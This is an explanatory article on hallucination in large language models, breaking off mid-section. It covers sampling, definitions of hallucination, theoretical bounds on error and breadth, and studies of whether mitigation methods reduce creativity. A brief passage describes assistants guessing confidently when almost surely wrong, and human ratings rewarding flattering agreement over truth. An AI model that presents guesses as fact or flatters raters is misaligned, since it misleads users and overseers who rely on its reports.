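# Uncertainty estimates and outside checks as alternatives to suppressing what AI models generate

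## What does it mean to check a model's output instead of suppressing it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next. This process produces useful answers, stories and ideas, but also fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One response is suppression, which means changing a model so that it generates less uncertain or unusual material. Another is to let the model generate, estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and test claims against something outside the model before anyone relies on them.

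### How a model samples text

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of randomness in AI agents, gives a toy example of four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At the ordinary setting, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the program picks a token other than the top candidate more than a third of the time.

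No step in this cycle checks the finished sentence against the facts. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies creativity and computing at the University of New South Wales, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith L. Downing that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 returned "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The subtitle belongs to a different paper, on alternative models of biological evolution. It was very plausible as a continuation because it fit the field and style.

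If the request had been for a short story about a biologist who publishes a controversial paper, the same sampling could have produced the same title, and it would have been a good detail. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the general point that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people apply the label only when the result is factually wrong (quoted in Willison, 2023). That usage describes the mechanism well, but it makes hallucination a synonym for generation, so anyone who wants to count errors needs a narrower definition.

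### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, in the narrower sense, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

Whether a statement is "false or unsupported" depends on what one compares it with. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reported that the agency approved it in 2019.

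A sentence can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general questions would call it true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference (the facts to check the output against) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In another of their examples, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels of alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won that prize, but the description of Murakami's themes is accurate, so a single verdict on the whole sentence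 would miss either the error or the accurate claim.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, uses "hallucination" more narrowly, only for text inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. The distinction helps developers diagnose faults, because a model that accurately repeats an outdated web page is wrong without having made anything up. But the broad definition is better for questions about harm, because a reader who acts on a wrong answer suffers the same harm from either kind of error and usually has no access to the training data.

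Researchers more often neglect the "presents as fact" half of the definition. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) includes it, counting a statement as a hallucination only if it comes "without qualifying language" and an expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also restrict the term to confident errors, and put "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe" in a separate category. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count admissions of ignorance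 along with confident falsehoods, in which case a model that learned to admit ignorance would score no better.

### Inventing and asserting

John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) distinguishes making something up from asserting it. Searle, a philosopher, compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a second lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden. Both women wrote plain literal English. Shanahan was committed to the truth of what she wrote, and readers could fault her if she had no evidence for it or did not believe it. On Searle's account, Murdoch made no such commitment because she was only pretending to assert, without intending to deceive, and conventions that readers share made this possible. Searle concluded that the author's intention identifies a text as fiction, rather than any grammatical or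 semantic property of the text.

That conclusion is awkward for language models, because it is doubtful that they have the relevant intentions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, review the objections to saying that chatbots assert anything: chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs, a grasp of other minds, or interests that losing credibility would harm. Williams and Bayne settle on an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". They also observe that worrying about hallucination presupposes that some outputs present things as facts, since hardly anyone minds falsehoods in a short story they asked for.

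System designers can leave the philosophical question open. If the sentence alone does not mark fiction, and the model's intentions are in doubt, then the request, the wording, or a label attached by the system has to mark it. That mark also has to survive processing. Software that breaks a text into claims for checking turns a guess into an assertion if it drops the word "likely". Liu and colleagues insist that such software keep "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims.

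### Altman's remark and Bown's reply

In September 2023, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage about the hardest part of the hallucination problem. According to the transcript in Salesforce's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, Altman replied that "a lot of the value from these systems" was "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He said that people who want to look something up already have databases, and that much of the new systems' power lay in coming up with new ideas. Users, he said, want the systems to be "creative when you want and factual when you want". A developer could take the naive approach of telling a model, "Never say anything that you're not 100% sure about", but he said the model would then lack "the magic that people like so much".

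Some accounts of the interview leave out the final condition. Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an edited version, ends the sentence at "so much", and TechCentral.ie (2023) reported that Altman saw value in errors. The condition matters because it shows that Altman was objecting to a crude method. Later in the conversation, he described intelligence as partly the ability "to come up with novel ideas and have a feedback loop to test those".

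In February 2023, a commenter quoted in Willison (2023) equated hallucination with creativity in a discussion of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The commenter called clamping down on it "super-boring", because Bing would then answer "I don't know" all the time or just read out its search results. The commenter's complaint was that Bing sounded too confident when it was guessing.

In a reply that also ran in Nautilus as *When AI Hallucinates* (2023), Bown wrote, "We humans are rather good at creativity without getting our facts all wrong." He drew on psychological research that describes creative work as a search for solutions when no known method will do. Such a search requires both generating candidates and evaluating them. In brainstorming, for instance, participants prioritize quantity and postpone judgement. Bown considered GPT-4 a powerful generator but left the final evaluation to the user,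 whose goals the model does not share. He cited a supermarket's recipe app that recommended a drink as refreshing when its ingredients would give off chlorine gas.

Altman and Bown disagree less than their exchange suggests. Altman used "hallucinate" to mean producing anything not already on record, whereas Bown meant producing falsehoods that users mistake for information, and both wanted ideas to be tested after they are generated. They still disagree about whether developers can remove the falsehoods from the generator itself without also losing ideas, and neither offered a measurement. Bown's comparison with people shows that imagination and accuracy can coexist in something that has an evaluator, but not that a generator can be made more accurate without becoming less imaginative. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that creativity and factuality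 are "fundamentally at odds", since both depend on how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

### Forms of suppression

Altman's "naive way" is one of several methods that act on generation itself:

- **Low temperature** sharpens the probabilities before sampling; in the four-token example, halving the temperature raises the top token from 64% to about 87%.
- **Altered decoding** changes which tokens the sampler may draw, as in top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest.
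- **Activation steering** edits the numbers inside the network while it runs, so as to push the output towards some property such as caution.
- **Training towards refusal or safe answers** rewards the model for declining or for giving conventional replies, and so changes the model permanently.

These methods act before anyone has seen or tested the candidate output. An improbable token may begin a false citation or a good hypothesis, and a lower temperature makes both rarer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* associates low temperatures with accurate but repetitive text. However, when the most probable continuation is false, lowering the temperature makes the falsehood more likely. There is no standard right setting. Developers usually find one by ad hoc experiment for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

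### One request, checked claim by claim

Suppose a scientist asks a system what biologists know about a protein, P, and which new hypotheses about P might be worth testing. The system first lets its generator draft freely. It then splits the draft into separate claims and gives each one a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the claim is to be correct. Next it passes the claims to a validator, which is whatever tests a proposed output, whether a document, a program, an experiment, a person or another model. Finally, it acts on the result. The claims and figures below are invented for illustration.

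| Claim in the draft | Confidence | Result of the check | What the scientist receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is 412 amino acids long | 0.97 | A protein database agrees | A plain statement, with the database entry |
| P sits in the mitochondria | 0.70 | One experiment supports this, another does not | A qualified statement that mentions both experiments |
| A named 2019 paper describes P's structure | 0.90 | No index lists such a paper | Nothing; the system withholds the claim |
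| P protects a second protein, Q, from heat | 0.15 | Nobody has tested it; no known result rules it out | A conjecture, labelled as one, with an experiment that could test it |

Confidence is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Even a well-calibrated system will get about one in ten of the claims it rates at 0.90 wrong, so the missing paper does not by itself show bad calibration. It does show why the system also needs a validator. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wrong fact asserted with high confidence as the worst case for methods that rely on a model's own uncertainty.

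Asking the generator again doesn't always work either. Kim and colleagues asked models each test question in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. Rewording the question corrected some wrong answers, but others stayed wrong under every condition, and they expect that fixing those will probably require outside knowledge or retraining. For the facts about P, using outside knowledge means fetching database entries and papers, as in retrieval-augmented generation.

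If the scientist had asked only for the 2019 paper, the system should have abstained, meaning declined to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". A model trained to refuse might have given the same reply. But the checking system had a candidate answer that failed a test, and the scientist can inspect that test. The developer can also set a different confidence threshold (the level below which the system abstains or seeks a check) for a different user without retraining.

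The hypotheses need different checks from the rest of the draft. A threshold of 0.90 across the whole draft would delete the conjecture about heat and leave the scientist with little more than a database extract. But if the system treated references as leniently as conjectures, it would let the nonexistent paper through. As *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) notes, scientists sometimes reach useful hypotheses by linking concepts that seem unrelated, and in a model such a leap can resemble what people label hallucination. So the validator has to check whether a hypothesis fits known results, whether someone has already proposed it, and whether an experiment could settle it. It still has to check the hypothesis's premises as factual claims. If the conjecture assumes that P and Q occur in the same part of the cell, the validator checks that assumption against the database.

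*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) evaluated a system of this kind, which puts external search, adversarial critique and a filter between speculation and the final hypothesis. The study concluded that this separation can turn some divergent outputs into more structured hypotheses that people can evaluate, and that it seemed to help most where an idea must survive strong external constraints. The study scored structure, originality, feasibility and non-duplication, but cautioned that these scores are no substitute for scientific validation. The conjecture about P would leave such a system as a candidate for laboratory testing, still with a good chance of being false. If a colleague then pasted it into a grant application without the label marking it as a guess, readers could mistake it for an established claim.

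## Why do models produce falsehoods, and must a model that avoids them say less?

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors as an ordinary statistical consequence of how developers train models, and argues that they would arise even if the training text contained no errors. Nature published a later version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

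### Generating text and classifying it

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text so that it assigns high probability to similar text. They later train it further to act as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible strings of text that a base model might generate into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

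They compare generation with a task they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the strings in this test come from the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A classifier has to tell which are valid. Any base model can serve as the classifier: it passes a string if the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test strings on which this classifier is wrong. The central result connects the two rates:

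error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same strings.

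The inequality follows from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it more often than a random draw from E would. If it rejects a valid string, the model gives that string a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose such rejected strings make up 10% of the training text. The model then also puts about 10% of its probability, give or take δ, on strings that don't exceed this threshold. The valid strings among them can hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of two arises because valid strings and errors each make up half of the test.

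Ordinary training keeps δ small. It minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that rises when the model gives low probability to the training text. If δ were large, training could still reduce this penalty by scaling the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, but this is a much weaker property than having calibrated confidence. Even a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero. δ also depends on how often the model generates certain strings, not on the confidence it gives each claim. A system can therefore attach well-calibrated confidence to its claims and withhold the doubtful ones without contradicting the inequality.

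The bound matters only where classification is hard. Models seldom misspell words, because valid and invalid spellings are easy to separate. Sometimes classification is hard because of a weakness in the model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. A better model can avoid such errors, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that is missing from the training text.

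### Facts that appear only once

You can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so a model has to learn each birthday separately. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. This builds on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. He approximated the probability that the next item will be new by the share of the sample made up of items seen once.

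If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays it gives only once (a singleton rate of 20%), then roughly a fifth of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people at about that rate, and each time only one of 365 possible dates is right. This is the reasoning behind the paper's example, in which a 20% singleton rate implies errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

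That figure leaves out some corrections. With N training examples, the theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much in general. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

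Miao and Kearns tested that earlier version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations showed that changing how much of the training set was novel changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism, but the theorem assumes that correct answers are random and independent and that each fact can be written only one way. Many real facts are easier to guess than random ones, such as a person's nationality, which often follows from where they grew up. The singleton rate therefore shouldn't be read as a chatbot's error rate on questions in general.

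### Systems that avoid the errors

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues give both examples and conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The bound does not force errors on such systems because their δ is large, meaning that they no longer imitate their training text. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, repeats the point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

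*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2024) proved no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But they defined hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the true answer. By that definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever a true answer exists. Their theorem therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it allows for a model that never presents a falsehood as fact.

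A model that declines to guess at arbitrary facts loses very few correct answers. If it guessed the birthdays of a thousand people whose birthdays it never saw, it would get about three right and 997 wrong. It loses more by abstaining when its guesses are better. Withholding a thousand answers that each have a 60% chance of being correct would prevent about 400 falsehoods but also withhold about 600 truths. Assistants often guess even when they are almost certain to be wrong, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

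Abstention is easiest to define for single questions. A scientist asking for hypotheses or a novelist asking for plots wants many outputs from a large range, and a system that is always right might still cover only a small part of that range.

### Can a generator be both valid and broad?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, formalized this worry as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which we can think of as all the correct statements about some world. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list of candidates and reveals its members one by one, eventually showing all of them. After each example, the generator has to output a member that the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. The generator wins if, after some finite time, it makes no more mistakes.

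Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the candidate languages are the even numbers and the powers of two. The number 6 is a valid output if the language is the even numbers, but not if it is the powers of two. A cautious generator can output 32, which belongs to both. If it only outputs numbers that belong to both, it will never be wrong, but it will also never produce 6, 10 or 12, even when they are correct.

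Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. Their algorithm uses the same cautious approach. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how it keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and outputs a string from far down the chain. After enough examples, the chain includes the true language and every candidate below it is a subset, so the outputs are valid. Early on, the algorithm generates too broadly and makes errors. Later, its outputs may come from an ever smaller part of the language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to mode collapse, where a generator loses variety. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss.

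With only two candidate languages, a generator can be both valid and fully broad. It generates powers of two until a number such as 6 appears among the examples, then switches to the even numbers. This fails when there are infinitely many candidates, as an adaptation of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof for a related problem shows. Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". The adversary first shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A generator that aims to be both valid and fully broad must eventually exclude −2, in case the language starts at −1. Once it does, the adversary shows −2 and continues as if the language started there, until the generator excludes −3. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every whole number, while the generator keeps excluding valid ones. A generator that only had to be valid could keep naming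 larger positive numbers.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) call a generator broad if the probability that it can output every unseen member of the language approaches one as the training examples accumulate. They proved that no model that generates text token by token can be both valid and broad for any collection of candidate languages in which no algorithm can eventually identify the true language from correct examples alone. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that most collections of interest meet this condition. The result also applies to systems in which a language model calls other programs, since a larger generator can simulate the whole system.

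Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a slightly weaker requirement, under which a generator may omit any finite number of valid strings. The same obstacle applies if the set of strings the generator can output eventually stops changing.

### How much breadth remains

A generator that can't produce every string in the true language may still produce a large share of them. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure this breadth by listing the language's strings in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and finding what share of the first n strings the generator ever produces as n grows. The lower density is the lowest value this share keeps returning to in the long run. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero.

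Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that stays valid and achieves a density of at least 1/2 for every countable collection of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary takes turns with the generator and can reveal half of the strings first, even when there is only one candidate language and nothing to be unsure about. On average, then, a generator need not give up any breadth to stay valid.

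An average can hide large gaps, however. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) describe the positive whole numbers with a short run removed after each power of two, each run one number longer than the last. The density of what remains is 1, yet the gaps grow without limit. The application they have in mind is embeddings, which represent texts as points in space so that similar texts lie close together. A gap there would be a family of related statements that the generator almost never produces. They proved that for some collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty. So a model might cover most of a field and still miss a line of thought, which would matter more to someone looking for new hypotheses than to someone looking up known facts.

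### Allowing a few errors

Two groups asked in 2026 what a generator gains if it never quite stops making mistakes. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) added deadlines, so that a string counts towards breadth only if the generator produces it in time, with more plausible strings due earlier. For some collections of languages, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes has zero breadth by this measure, called timely density, however generous the deadlines. An adversary shows examples from a small language for a very long time before revealing that the true language is larger. A generator that must eventually stop making mistakes has to stay within the small language in case it is the true one, so it misses the deadlines for the larger language's other strings.

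If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that falls towards zero, it can recover the full density of 1/2, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. The total number of errors still grows without limit. For example, if the string ranked i is due by step i², the share of errors among the first t outputs must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, which is one in a thousand at a million outputs.

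In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) dropped the deadlines and studied collections too large to number. They showed that for some of these, no generator can succeed with only finitely many errors, but one can succeed if it keeps making errors at a rate that approaches zero. They also found a collection for which no error rate, however high, allows any breadth, so tolerating errors can help but doesn't guarantee variety. They note that a generator can keep its error rate low by repeating correct strings, even if a large fraction of its distinct outputs is wrong.

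Both papers count every invalid output as a failure because the game has no way to mark an output as a guess. A working system can label guesses as such, or send them to a validator before any reader sees them. Exploratory outputs handled this way add breadth without presenting falsehoods as fact.

### Learning from marked errors

Correct examples can never show that a candidate language is too large. In the number illustration, every power of two is also even, so seeing more powers of two never rules out the even numbers. A single example marked as wrong, such as "6 is not in the language", does.

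Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a generator can be both valid and broad for every countable collection if it receives marked errors as well as correct examples. The underlying argument goes back to Gold's 1967 work. A teacher eventually labels every possible string as right or wrong, and the learner always picks the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the true one disagrees with it about some string, so it is ruled out once that string is labeled. Only finitely many candidates precede the true one, so the learner eventually settles on it and can then generate all of its strings.

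Detection follows the same pattern. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, gave a detector examples from the true language and let it ask whether particular strings were among a model's possible outputs. Its job was to decide whether the model could ever output something false. If the true language is the even numbers, a model that generates multiples of four should pass and one that generates multiples of three should fail. They proved that a detector trained only on correct examples can succeed for exactly those collections in which an algorithm could identify the true language, and that labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection. (They also remark that no detector exists for the collection made up of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That seems to be a slip, since the smallest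 number shown eventually reveals the language, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

This detector evaluates a whole model, but users usually want to know whether one claim is true. Detection in the limit is trivial for a single claim, because the detector can label it false until it appears among the examples. That label will eventually be correct, but it doesn't help a reader who has to decide today whether to believe the claim.

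### From the theorems to working systems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan state that their generator can't check whether a string belongs to the true language. For particular strings, people can check this with a protein database, a proof checker or an experiment. The impossibility results therefore apply to a generator that learns from correct text alone, not to one combined with an external validator. In an early example of this combination, Hanneke and colleagues (2018) trained a model by querying a source that indicated whether outputs were valid. Kalai and colleagues note that this method needed a reasonable amount of data but too much computation.

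The favourable theorems assume verdicts that are always right and eventually cover every string. Human feedback falls well short of this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that people who rate a model's responses prefer those that agree with them, so a high rating may reward flattery rather than truth. Reliably labelling a new scientific hypothesis may take months of laboratory work, and a rater who marks an unfamiliar but correct idea as wrong would teach the model to avoid it.

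Most of these results also don't give the number of examples after which a generator will have learned enough. However many powers of two it has seen, the next example might still be 6. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the probability of generating anything invalid can fall exponentially with the number of examples if breadth isn't required. But the rate depends on the unknown source of the examples, so a developer can't use the result to work out how much training data is needed. Some newer work, including *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026), measures performance over a fixed number of steps instead.

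All the theorems treat a string as either valid or invalid, but nobody can tell which label fits the conjecture that one protein protects another from heat until somebody tests it. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that real statements may not fit these categories, and argue that a negative result in a simplified model suggests that the real problem is even harder. Their argument is only partly convincing, because real text does not come from an adversary who waits for the generator to commit, and real developers can consult databases and experts.

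Full breadth is also a strict requirement. It gives a trivial variation on a known sentence the same weight as a new idea, and a scientist who wants ten good hypotheses doesn't need a system that could produce every valid one. Ganju and colleagues observe that the starkest predictions of mode collapse are "increasingly out of step with empirical reality". The theorems show that validity and breadth can conflict, but how much variety a particular model loses under a particular method has to be measured.

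## Do methods that reduce hallucination make models less creative?

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025), Mohor and colleagues tested whether three methods that developers use to reduce hallucination also make models less creative. One method slightly reduced creativity, one mostly increased it and one made little difference. The researchers had expected such methods to suppress creativity in general.

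In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions that check the draft, and then revises it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant documents to the model's input. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers" (*DoLa*, 2023), changes the probabilities used to sample each token, so it is the only one of the three that counts as suppression. The team ran these methods on open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

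### How the two benchmarks score creativity

Psychologists since J. P. Guilford have distinguished convergent creativity, solving a problem within its constraints, from divergent creativity, producing many different or unusual ideas. Mohor's team used two benchmarks that each measure both kinds.

The NeoCoder benchmark contains 199 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, with about 30 human solutions to each. It forbids up to five programming techniques, one after another, so that a model has to find less obvious solutions. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid the forbidden techniques. For the divergent score, a second language model (GPT-5-mini) lists the techniques in each program, and the score is the share of those techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. A program that uses five techniques, one of which no human solver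 used, scores 20%. An unusual technique counts toward this score even if the program doesn't work.

CS4 tests story writing with 50 instructions, each with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. GPT-4 writes a first version, and the model under test revises it to meet the constraints. The convergent score multiplies the share of constraints the story meets by a rating of its coherence. The divergent score measures how little the wording repeats. For sequences of two, three and four words, the benchmark divides the number of different sequences in the story by the total number, then multiplies the three ratios. This score gives no credit for an original plot, so a story with a stock plot can score well if its wording rarely repeats.

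### Results by method

The table gives changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method, so a rise of 10% would take a score from 0.20 to 0.22. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints.

| Method | NeoCoder (programs) | CS4 (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | LLaMA 1B up to about +12.5%; LLaMA 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B −3% to +2% | LLaMA 1B and 8B +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B about +2% |
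| DoLa | LLaMA 1B −2.5% to −1%; Mistral 7B mostly below zero, from −2.5% to +3%; LLaMA 8B, LLaMA 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B −1% to −0.5% | LLaMA 1B down to about −8%; LLaMA 8B and Mistral 7B −3% to −2% |
| RAG | LLaMA 70B up to about +3%; LLaMA 8B down to about −5%; the other three within 3% of zero | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed under any method.

Most of these effects are small. Each figure averages three runs, and Mistral's DoLa result switches from a loss to a gain and back as the number of constraints changes, so a shift of 1% or 2% could easily be noise. The gain from Chain of Verification is larger and appears on both benchmarks. Mohor and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft makes a model consider other solutions, but they didn't isolate the cause, and a model that revised its draft without any checking questions might improve as much.

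The RAG experiment is a weak test of retrieval. Codeforces presents its problems as little stories, while the retrieval system searched tutorials, documentation and code. The three passages it added often lacked the method the problem required. Documents containing an unfamiliar method might well have increased variety.

The study also reports no hallucination scores, so it doesn't show how many falsehoods a method prevented for each point of creativity gained or lost. The stories have no facts to get wrong, and the closest measure of accuracy on the other tasks is NeoCoder's convergent score, which none of the methods improved much. The methods may not have made the models any more reliable on these tasks. The study does show that a method that has reduced hallucination elsewhere doesn't necessarily make a model's output less varied.

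### How DoLa contrasts layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 3-8B, and normally only the last layer's output sets the token probabilities. It is also possible to compute probabilities from an earlier layer. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, and scores each token by how much its probability has grown between the two:

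score = log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

In an invented example, a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is". An earlier layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 10%, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary sampling would choose Sydney slightly more often. But Sydney's probability has grown by a factor of only 1.125, while Canberra's has grown fourfold. DoLa weights each answer by this growth, so if these were the only two candidates, it would choose Canberra 78% of the time. The method relies on the later layers contributing factual knowledge that the earlier ones lack.

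When a model writes a story, the later layers have no right answer to supply, and DoLa's subtraction penalizes words that already had a high probability in the early layers, including good ones. Mohor and colleagues suspect that early layers hold the more exploratory representations, which DoLa then subtracts. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict whether a model was about to write a divergently creative program, and the classifiers worked better on early layers than on later ones. When the team amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in LLaMA and Qwen-Coder and convergent creativity did not fall. Classifiers trained on LLaMA's programs did not help Qwen-Coder, so the layers have to be chosen separately for each model.

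The result may have a simpler explanation, because the formula in the study also discards every token whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, whereas the unmodified models sampled from the whole vocabulary. Removing unlikely tokens would make the wording less varied even if early layers had nothing to do with creativity. The team did not test this cut-off on its own.

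### A trade-off across layers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured errors and creativity in the same outputs. It used 856 general-knowledge questions with at least three accepted answers each, and sampled 50 answers per question from various layers of four LLaMA models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Its hallucination score is the share of answers that are wrong. Its creativity score is the number of different meanings among the correct answers, counted after software grouped answers that are close in meaning.

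One of their questions is what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. "Nothing happens" and "the seeds pass through your digestive system" are correct answers of different types, so they add two points of creativity. "You will become a wizard" is a hallucination.

He et al. found that the creativity and hallucination scores tend to rise together. The larger models gave more distinct correct answers and also more wrong ones, although this comparison mixes different generations of LLaMA. The last layer often did not give the best balance between variety and accuracy. In LLaMA 2-7B, layer 8 of 32 had a high combined score at both temperatures they tried, though not the highest at the lower one. The researchers suggest that the final layers make answers more uniform as well as more accurate. The combined score weights variety and accuracy equally, so someone who cares more about accuracy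 would choose a different layer.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Chain of Verification result, because the two teams measured different things. An odd program that doesn't run raises NeoCoder's divergent score, but He and colleagues would count it as an error, and they give errors no credit for creativity. In their study, creativity and hallucination rise together because a model that spreads its answers more widely reaches more right answers and more wrong ones. If a validator then removed the wrong answers, every distinct correct answer would remain, so the trade-off applies only to unchecked output. Avoiding it takes a validator that can recognize correct answers, and the researchers had one only because they chose questions with known answers.

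### Are creativity and knowledge separable in the weights?

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) made models more creative and tested what happened to their knowledge. They gave each model contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and looked for weights (parameters that scale the signals inside the network) that ranked as important for the first kind of prompt but not for the second. They judged a weight's importance by its size and the strength of the signal it receives. They then made the selected weights larger.

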